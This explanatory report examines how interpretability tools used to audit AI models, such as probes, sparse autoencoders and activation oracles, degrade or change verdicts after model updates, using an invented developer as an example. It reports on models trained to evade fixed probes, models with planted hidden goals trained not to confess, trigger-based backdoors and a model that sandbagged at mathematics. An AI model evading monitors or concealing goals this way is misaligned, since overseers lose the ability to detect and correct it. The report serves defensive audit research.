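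Anthropic's rule on safeguards is more promising. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. If a report described an activation monitor, Anthropic couldn't switch it off without reporting the change. But the rule is about what the company does, so it might not apply if the monitor kept running and became less accurate. Including a minimum accuracy in the description would help, because Anthropic would then have to measure the monitor's accuracy to know whether the description was still true.

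Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals for improving its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February the company gave itself until January 1, 2027, to develop an internal method that was at least as good as its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards. It reached the goal on October 6 and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later. A target date like this can lead a company to build a new method, but it doesn't determine when to use the method again.

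Google DeepMind's trigger doesn't fill this gap because it responds only to gains in capability. OpenAI's trigger works only if someone notices that a classifier or probe has failed.

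## How much interpretability evidence survives a change of model

When an update shifts a model's activations, a probe may stop working or keep working. To test this, researchers fit a probe to one model, freeze it and score it on an updated version. In the experiments so far, some frozen probes performed as well as before and others performed close to chance. Larger changes to the model didn't always reduce the probe's performance more.

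### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models (models before instruction tuning) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each base model. One was the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model.

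The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe) and "How can I kill a person?" (unsafe). Tsatsos scored each probe only on types of request it had not been fitted on.

The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

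On the base models, the probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. Tsatsos repeated the test with about 2,000 prompts from another benchmark and found changes between −0.015 and +0.053. There was no sign of a general decline, but the XSTest results don't rule out a modest loss, because the uncertainty for one of the distilled models extends to about −0.045.

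### Why a rotation can leave a probe working

The models' internals had changed considerably. For each model, Tsatsos calculated a "safety direction", which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average activation on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30 to 35 degrees, and instruction tuning by 17 to 34 degrees.

A probe can keep working after the safety direction rotates because its score, *Wh + b*, depends only on the part of the activation that lies along *W*. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the probe uses only the horizontal one. In the base model, the average unsafe prompt lies 3 units to the right of the average safe prompt. In the successor, it lies 3 units to the right and 2 units up. The safety direction has rotated by 34 degrees, but the average scores are still 3 units apart. If the gap had instead shrunk to 1 unit without any rotation,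 the probe would have become much worse at telling the prompts apart.

Even a rotation that does affect the probe costs little at these angles. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally wide, round clouds, and the distance between their centres is *d* times their spread. The AUC is then

*AUC = Φ(d / √2)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the safety direction rotates away from the probe by an angle *θ*, the probe keeps a share cos *θ* of the distance. A probe with an AUC of 0.93 would fall to 0.90 after a rotation of 30 degrees and to 0.77 after 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, it would be guessing.

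On the distilled models, the real probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts from the angles alone. This suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes, although four models are too few to be sure. On XSTest, the only three losses came with the three largest rotations, but each loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

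The rotation was also not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. An auditor therefore could not conclude from the safety direction's 35-degree rotation alone that the model's handling of harmful requests had changed.

### What a stable AUC can hide

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that lowers every score equally doesn't change it. But the alarm at Northgate, the invented company, would then miss the deceptive answer from the earlier example.

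Tsatsos found a shift in the opposite direction. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, even though their AUC had hardly fallen anywhere. A developer therefore needs to check both the threshold and the AUC after an update.

The probes may also have kept working after the change of model partly because they responded to wording. A simple classifier that used only the text of the prompt had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. On the second benchmark, its AUC was 0.64, barely below the weakest probe's 0.67, while the best probe reached 0.84. Any successor model has to represent the words it is given, so a probe that relies on alarming words could be easier to carry over. A probe for a hidden goal would not have this advantage.

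The effect of heavy reinforcement learning on the probes remains untested. Tsatsos tried some published models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. It is therefore unsurprising that the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. This gap is important because leading developers now rely on very large reinforcement learning runs, such as the one OpenAI put on hold in August.

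### Smaller updates that broke probes

A much smaller update can do more harm than distillation. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, across six layers and twelve kinds of update. Repeated fits brought the total to 2,520 combinations. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

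Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run, was nearly harmless. The median loss was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the method. Only about 2% of the 840 combinations had a big drop, and none failed.

Fine-tuning with LoRA was much worse. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so it is a popular way to customize a model with little compute. It caused a big drop in 43% of the combinations, and about one in seven failed. When Duan applied LoRA to a model that had already been quantized, 54% had a big drop.

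This difference makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve what a model does, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Even when fine-tuning adds few weights, it can shift activations so that a frozen probe no longer fits them.

The losses also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The table covers all updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms | Share with a big drop |
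|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −7 percentage points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10 percentage points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −12 percentage points | 21% |
| Requests a model should refuse (XSTest) | −0.005 | −3 percentage points | 8% |

The most stable probe used the XSTest prompts, as Tsatsos's probes did, so Tsatsos may have tested a kind of probe that is unusually easy to carry over to a changed model. The least stable probe detected personal information, and some of Duan's fine-tuning taught the models to remove such information from text.

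The third column shows why a small fall in AUC can matter. The high-stakes probe's AUC fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate for high-stakes prompts fell by 12 percentage points at a threshold with 1% false alarms. A monitor that reads a billion tokens a day needs a very low false-alarm rate, so a developer should measure the detection rate at the threshold it will use.

### Repairing a stale probe

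In Duan's experiment, fine-tuning rarely erased the information that the probes had detected, but it changed the direction in the model's activations that encoded this information. New probes fitted to the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples, but Duan also found a repair that doesn't. Northgate could run the same unlabelled prompts through its January and July models, fit a matrix *A* that turns each July activation *h′* into an estimate of the January one, and feed *Ah′* to the old probe. Duan tried this on 111 stale combinations and repaired all of them, counting a combination as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC. That criterion is lenient, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. To use this method, Northgate would have to keep the January model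 or store its activations.

Another solution is to build a probe that depends less on the exact coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. The angle between an activation *u* and an anchor *v* is

*arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )*

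A probe can take as input the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, instead of the activation itself. If fine-tuning rotates all activations together, their coordinates change but the angles between them stay the same. To reuse the probe, the developer only needs to run the anchors through the updated model, without labelling anything. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment and found that probes that combined all layers in this way degraded less after fine-tuning and quantization than ordinary probes.

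A fixed probe also stops providing independent evidence about an updated model if the developer used that probe as a training target. The model can learn to produce activations that get past the fixed probe while a newly fitted probe still detects the harmful content. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

### Long training runs

A probe may also have to keep working throughout a long training run. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem, such as one in mathematics or programming. They fitted two types of probe to the open model OLMo3-7B after 200,000 steps of its initial training, then applied the probes to later checkpoints, up to the last one, after more than 1.4 million steps.

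One type of probe is a small separate network that reads activations from all layers. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75. The other type uses LoRA to add small corrections to the model's own weights, and its AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.57 because the corrections no longer suited the changed weights. When Liu and colleagues fitted a new LoRA probe at 1.4 million steps, it again scored 0.67 on that checkpoint, so the information was still available.

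The separate network's performance also fell only modestly on another model, Apertus-8B, where its AUC went from 0.78 to 0.74 as training continued from 400,000 to 2.6 million steps. These results concern predicting task success, which is quite different from detecting deception. They are also little evidence of how long simple linear probes last, since those scored only 0.58 to begin with.

### Carrying a probe to a different model

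An ordinary probe trained on one model can be useless on another, independently trained model, even if it runs. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activation vectors have the same number of dimensions, and the probes did no better than chance.

Anchored probes can run on models of any size because the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors. For example, Bakker and Louizos fitted one to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this probe had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for a probe fitted directly to the larger model.

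But the method sometimes failed without an obvious reason. Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem worked across several models, but scored only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe fitted to that model scored 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the information. Northgate would have needed some labelled examples from the new model to discover this failure.

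Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tried a more direct method on 30 pairings of six models. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models in each pair, calculated the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. On several tasks about the prompt, such as whether a request was harmful, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance, more than with their version of the anchored method.

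The results were worse for sycophancy, where the probe has to predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of one common type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because two models often give in on different prompts. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, but a prompt that makes the January model sycophantic may not have this effect on the July model. Even a probe that detected the same thing as before would then give wrong answers.

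Interpretability audits are mostly about properties that depend on the model, such as whether it is deceptive or pursues a hidden goal. Northgate would therefore need fresh labels based on the new model's behaviour.

### When a model uses the same information differently

A probe can also keep working after a model update even though the conclusion an auditor drew from it no longer holds. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what models represent with what they answer in six open base models and their post-trained versions.

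In one task, the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average. In another task, the models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Berlin is not in Germany". Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models answered poorly, but post-training corrected this.

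A small amount of training can change how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while probes that read the text itself changed little.

Suppose Northgate's January model recognises false statements and points them out. After an update, a probe might still detect this recognition as accurately as before, even though the model now tells users the statements are true. If Northgate checked only the probe, it would conclude that nothing important had changed. It also needs to check whether the model's behaviour still follows from what the probe detects.

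Laubrock's work may explain why Duan found larger losses than Tsatsos. In the later layers of two models, Laubrock found the effect of post-training in the activations after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, which comes after the request, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the bare request. This explanation is only a conjecture, because Duan and Tsatsos also used different updates and mostly different models. If it is right, the same update could degrade a probe at one position in the prompt but not at another.

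### Dictionaries on updated models

Sparse autoencoders take much more compute to train than probes, so reusing them would save a developer more work. In 2024, researchers applied autoencoders trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the chat model's ability to predict text remained. Tsatsos reports that on Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's autoencoder preserved only about 25%. The researchers attributed this failure to an unusually large difference in weights between the two versions of Gemma.

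*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Dictionaries trained on the base models reconstructed the activations of chat models 7% to 8% worse. About 5 points of this came from testing on conversations instead of ordinary text, and only 2 or 3 from the change of model. A developer that saw a dictionary get worse after an update might therefore blame the new weights when the main cause was a new kind of input.

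Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an auditor's findings carry over. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens for which the base and chat models had clearly different activations. The dictionary could still describe both, but with different features. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

This matters most when an audit relies on a list of features to watch. Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, and did the same for the chat version. Only 5 features were on both lists. To test whether the features controlled refusals, they used each list to remove the corresponding direction from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the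 base model's list.

If Northgate carried over its list of warning features from the base model, the dictionary would still work and the features would still have sensible labels, but the company would be monitoring mostly the wrong features. It would have to select them again by running harmful and harmless prompts through the updated model, which takes much less compute than training a new dictionary.

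Whether a dictionary still works after a model changes can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a language model that doesn't have to write text from left to right, and tested them on the instruction-tuned version. They worked at most layers but not at the deepest one.

### Dictionaries on compressed models

Companies also make models cheaper by pruning them, which means removing some of the weights. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Dictionaries trained on the original models worked nearly as well on the pruned models as dictionaries trained from scratch on the pruned models.

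How well a dictionary of features still works after a model is pruned depends on how the weights to remove are chosen. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested a dictionary for Gemma 3 1B that failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations. This rose to 2.4% after half of the weights were removed with Wanda, a method that considers both the size of a weight and the strength of the signals it receives. A simpler method that removes the smallest weights raised it to 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Two pruned versions of a model can therefore need different treatment in an audit even if they have the same number of weights.

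Quantization may also do more damage to dictionaries than it did to Duan's probes. Duan notes that compression can damage dictionary features even when the model predicts text as well as before. A developer that checks only the quality of a compressed model's output could miss this damage.

### What predicts decay

The kind of training is a better guide to whether probes will keep working than the amount of training. Duan's LoRA updates trained only a small number of additional weights and often ruined probes, while DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 examples left Tsatsos's probes almost unaffected. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes differed, but it shows that a small update can't be assumed to leave probes intact.

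A compute-based trigger could miss changes that call for new tests and also require tests that aren't needed. Northgate's rule requires new tests when effective compute has tripled, and a low-compute round of fine-tuning would fall far short of that. The long OLMo3 run, by contrast, had taken more than seven times as many training steps by the end as when Liu and colleagues fitted their first probes. Such a run could easily set off the trigger, but one type of probe still worked while the other performed close to chance. Growth in compute can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both types.

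The obvious measures of change in the activations have also disappointed. Tsatsos concluded that the angle of rotation was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible ways of matching two models' activations fitted the sample sentences better but transferred probes less well. An overall measure of similarity gives weight to many directions that a particular probe doesn't use.

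Duan had some success predicting which probes would fail before testing them on the updated model. Duan based the predictions on the kind of update, the layer, the property and several measurements of the original probe and its activations. For kinds of update, properties or models left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for a simple table of average losses. For left-out models, however, the predictions were hardly better than the table. Duan recommends using such predictions to decide which probes to check first, but still checking all of them after fine-tuning.

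It is unclear how far these results apply to the audits that developers most need. Almost all of the experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The probes detected simple properties for which researchers had plenty of labelled examples, but nobody has a comparable collection of examples of real hidden goals.

The closest evidence comes from models that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when they encountered a trigger. According to Tsatsos, the researchers found in 2024 that a direction for detecting the trigger worked across models with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across different base models. A switch to a new base model would therefore be a good reason to repeat an audit, even if the new model were no larger or more capable.

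## What happens when the interpreter changes

Replacing or retraining an interpreter, or rewording a question, can change an audit's verdict even if the audited model stays the same. Better elicitation can change the result of a capability evaluation in a loosely similar way, but if better prompts let a model break into a mock network, that proves the ability exists. A new interpreter can change a verdict in either direction and be wrong, because it may report a hidden goal that doesn't exist or miss one that the old interpreter could detect.

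### How automated explanations work

A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels and test them. Delisle and Tan did this for eight models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

1. They ran each model on Wikipedia articles and recorded where each selected feature was active.
2. For each feature, they collected up to 30 short excerpts, including the ten with the strongest activation.
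3. A language model, the explainer, read these excerpts and described in one sentence what the feature responds to. A description might be "names of explosives".
4. A second language model, the scorer, received only this sentence and up to 100 excerpts from other articles, about half of which activated the feature. It estimated for each excerpt how likely the feature was to be active.
5. They calculated the AUC of these estimates, for which 0.5 again means guessing.

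A low score can mean that the feature has no simple meaning, that the explainer missed the meaning, or that the scorer misunderstood a good description. A high score has limits too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count correct predictions on unseen text as only moderate evidence for a description. Stronger evidence requires harder tests, such as checking whether the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

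### When the explainer and the scorer trade places

Delisle and Tan used a Qwen model and a Mistral model, then repeated the whole procedure with the models' roles swapped. The table shows some of the average scores. The "most important" features are those whose removal worsens the model's predictions the most.

| Features | Qwen explains, Mistral scores | Mistral explains, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
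| Pythia-1.4B, 100 most important | 0.551 | 0.669 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 100 random | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, 100 most important | 0.470 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 most important | 0.835 | 0.831 |

Within each row, the audited model and dictionary are the same. If Northgate required an average of 0.6, Pythia's most important features would fail with one arrangement and pass with the other. Northgate couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed amount, because the scores for random features moved in the opposite direction and those for Llama hardly moved. The exchange also changed both roles at once, so it can't show which one caused the difference.

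This makes progress hard to measure. Delisle and Tan also trained an improved dictionary for Pythia-1.4B, which raised the score for the most important features from 0.551 to 0.732 with Qwen as the explainer, and from 0.669 to 0.743 with Mistral. The gain with Qwen was more than twice the gain with Mistral. If Northgate installed the new dictionary and switched between these explainers on the same day, it couldn't tell how much of the gain came from each change.

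### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Even retraining a dictionary on the same data can change its features, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order but changed the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

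On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, but one in ten reappeared in 5% or fewer. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still this unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace, or region of the activation space, in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same floor with no direction in common, if one uses north and east and the other uses distances along and across a diagonal corridor. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The dictionaries found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

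If Northgate's safety case relies on an alarm for one numbered feature, a retrained dictionary may have no equivalent feature. The information may instead be spread over several others. An alarm based on a whole subspace would be more likely to survive retraining, but it would be harder to explain what it detects.

Removing unstable features did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, which suggests that the features that matter most are usually reproducible. But Delisle and Tan found that, of the 50 most important features in their GPT-2 dictionaries, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The two results are compatible because more important features were slightly more reproducible across the dictionary as a whole, though not at the very top of the ranking, where auditors are most likely to look.

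Delisle and Tan traced the mismatch in features between runs to a few extremely large activation values, which make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variation in the activations. A dictionary can reconstruct this direction from many combinations of features, and different runs find different ones. Excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking largely solved the problem without retraining. At least 77.5% of the 50 most important remaining features then had a match in another run. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature that reappears doesn't necessarily have the meaning its label suggests.

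### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many points, without correcting for the number of tests, that some appeared significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, with randomly initialised neural networks in place of the fish. These networks have learned nothing, yet common methods still return plausible findings about them. In one demonstration, a probe fitted to a random version of the language model BERT could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive, because even random weights pass on some information about the words in the review. Such a probe's success on a trained model therefore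 can't show that training taught the model to recognise sentiment.

Automated explanations don't reliably reveal this problem either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, the feature descriptions could still get high scores. Comparing seeds did reveal the problem, because the share of stable features fell sharply.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Northgate would run the same analysis on its real model and on *B* randomised versions. If *r* of the randomised versions score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

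*p = (r + 1) / (B + 1)*

With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Northgate could make these versions without much compute by scrambling the activations at one layer or resetting a few layers instead of training new models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting how much a finding varies between seeds, datasets and other choices, and whether different explanations fit the evidence equally well.

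A comparison with random networks is still a weak test. It can show that a tool detects something the model learned, but not that the tool describes it correctly. To check the description, an auditor needs models whose hidden properties are already known.

### Blind tests on planted behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model without knowing which behaviour had been planted. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

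The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and extra tools sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. An auditor who had declared this model clean after a chat would probably have changed the verdict after adding one of these tools.

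But extra tools could also make the agent miss things. With transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. It detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the transcripts and explored less on its own. Tools that read or changed a model's internals lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

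A tool can produce useful evidence that the agent ignores or misunderstands, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Northgate should therefore test the tool and the agent together, and test them again when it replaces either. The agent did best with a tool that doesn't read internals, succeeding in 58% of runs. That tool had a helper model write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

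Newer interpreters may do better. Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, according to the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). But AuditBench's success rates can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, because every model in the test had something to find and wrong guesses weren't penalized.

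### Old and new activation oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) compared an existing way of training oracles with an improved one, using the same amount of training data. The new version learned from better questions and received activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. The overall score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the score for not inventing details rose from 69% to 85%.

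Some apparent failures of the old oracle came from how its answers were read, not from its training. Other researchers had found that it performed close to chance on tasks such as detecting sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues traced this largely to the oracle answering "No" to everything. On one sycophancy task, its accuracy was 0.50, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUC of 0.83. If Northgate had recorded those "No" answers as clean results, it could overturn some of them by comparing these probabilities, without replacing the oracle.

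Other settings matter just as much. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. One oracle named the word in 41% of cases when it answered freely and in 65% when it had to choose from 20 candidates. Another was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but 6% with activations from the middle. Northgate therefore has to record the question, the answer format and the layer along with the version of the oracle.

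Retraining an oracle on each new model is the obvious way to keep it up to date, but it can make the oracle less accurate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) also used models with secret words. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the word in 94% of cases. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

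The retrained oracles still contained the information, since a probe could find the word in their own activations, and removing the retraining from their middle layers partly restored their ability to name it. Perhaps the oracles learned to treat the secret as background because it was present in all the training activations. A hidden goal that affects everything a model does might disappear from an oracle's answers in the same way. The experiment covered only five words and one 8-billion-parameter model, and the effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the old oracle and compare its answers with the retrained one's.

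### Calibrating a new interpreter

Before Northgate compares old and new findings, it needs to know how often each interpreter is right on known cases, including models without the planted behaviour. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested tools on models with different planted words and found that "book" appeared in 40% of one model family's descriptions even when the planted word was something else. A test using only the "book" model would have greatly overstated the tool's accuracy.

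Suppose Northgate tests two interpreters on 50 models with planted behaviours and 50 clean ones, and believes that 10% of real models have such a problem. If an interpreter flags a share *d* of the problem models and a share *f* of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged model really has a problem is

*0.1d / (0.1d + 0.9f)*

| | Old interpreter | New interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Problem models flagged | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
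| Clean models flagged | 2 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Chance of a problem if flagged | 53% | 31% |
| Chance of a problem if not flagged | 6% | 3% |

The new interpreter finds twice as many problems, so its clean results are more reassuring, but its alarms are weaker evidence of a problem than the old one's. If Northgate counted alarms without calibrating, it might conclude that its models had become much worse. It could instead raise the new interpreter's threshold until it flags only 2 of the 50 clean models, as the old one does, and then compare how many problems the two find.

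An average can hide a serious weakness, so Northgate should look at the results for each kind of behaviour, particularly the behaviours its safety case depends on. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested one oracle on eight models that lied about hidden goals, with the threshold set for 2% false alarms on each. The oracle caught only 6% of the lies from a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, compared with 13% to 99% for the others.

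Calibration doesn't always need many examples. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, five labelled secret words were enough to tune a method that asks the oracle the same question 20 times and uses the agreement among its answers as its confidence. The best setting differed between oracles, so Northgate would have to tune it again after an upgrade. Asking the oracles how confident they were didn't work; one answered "100" almost every time.

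Once it has calibrated the new interpreter, Northgate can use it to read the January model's stored activations. This could reveal a problem that the old interpreter missed. It also helps to distinguish a change in the tool from a change in the model. If the new interpreter finds the same warning sign in the January and July activations, the sign probably didn't first appear in July. But stored activations may not be enough. For example, an oracle that reads five layers can't use an archive that contains only one, so Northgate should also keep the January weights and the audit prompts.

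Planted behaviours are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may have made the models easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more gradually. An interpreter that finds 80% of planted behaviours may therefore find a much smaller share of real ones, and the next interpreter upgrade could overturn even a well-calibrated clean result.

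## Detecting directly that a model's internals have changed

A developer could repeat an interpretability audit when the model's internals have changed, rather than relying on compute or elapsed time. Measuring the overall size of the change isn't enough, since the angle by which activations rotate poorly predicts whether a probe still works. More useful methods either re-score an existing tool on stored examples or compare two models in detail to find what training changed.

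### Re-scoring a probe on a fixed check set

A fixed check set is a stored set of labelled inputs that a developer uses to re-test an interpretability tool after each model update. Suppose a developer called Northgate has a probe for deception and 200 prompts that it knows lead its model to deceive. In January, the probe misses 10 of them (5%). The count will vary a little between checkpoints even if the probe works as well as before, so Northgate sets an alarm to trigger at 17 misses.

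If the probe misses each case independently with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm is

*P(17 or more misses) = Σ C(200, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ*

Here the sum runs from *k* = 17 to 200, and *C(200, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 200. If the miss rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 2.4% per checkpoint. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance of an alarm is 79%, so the rule catches a doubling about four times out of five. Over twelve checkpoints with a healthy probe, the chance of at least one false alarm is

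*1 − 0.976¹² ≈ 25%*

Northgate could raise the alarm threshold to avoid some false alarms, but it would then miss more real failures. A larger check set reduces both kinds of error.

| | 200 cases, alarm at 17 misses | 800 cases, alarm at 57 misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm at one checkpoint | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| At least one false alarm in twelve checkpoints | 25% | 6% |
| Alarm if the miss rate rises to 8% | 43% | 84% |
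| Alarm if the miss rate rises to 10% | 79% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes that each checkpoint is scored on a new sample of cases. Northgate re-scores the same cases, so it can use a more sensitive test that compares results case by case. Suppose the misses rise from 10 to 16, one short of the alarm, and the probe newly misses six cases and newly catches none. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six being new misses would be 1 in 64. Northgate would have good reason to investigate even without an alarm.

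Running 800 prompts takes little computing power, but labelling them is a lot of work, and labels for behaviour such as deception can become wrong when the model changes. Northgate therefore has to check the new model's answers before it attributes a miss to the probe.

### Checking the alarm threshold with harmless prompts

Harmless prompts can reveal whether a probe's alarm threshold still works, and they are much easier to collect than examples of deception. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of each harmful-request probe so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then froze the probes and thresholds and re-scored them across 16 public model updates.

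In 11 of 18 comparisons, this false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%, yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its old level, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged also fell, from 74% to 37%. A developer that watched only the number of alarms could have mistaken this for an improvement.

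Shire and Kim tested several ways to detect such changes on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

| Check after the update | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Has the AUC fallen sharply or become too low? | 2% | Not given here |
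| Has the estimated false-alarm rate doubled or halved? | 92% | 90% |
| Has the number of stored harmless prompts over the threshold doubled or halved? | 94% | 89% |

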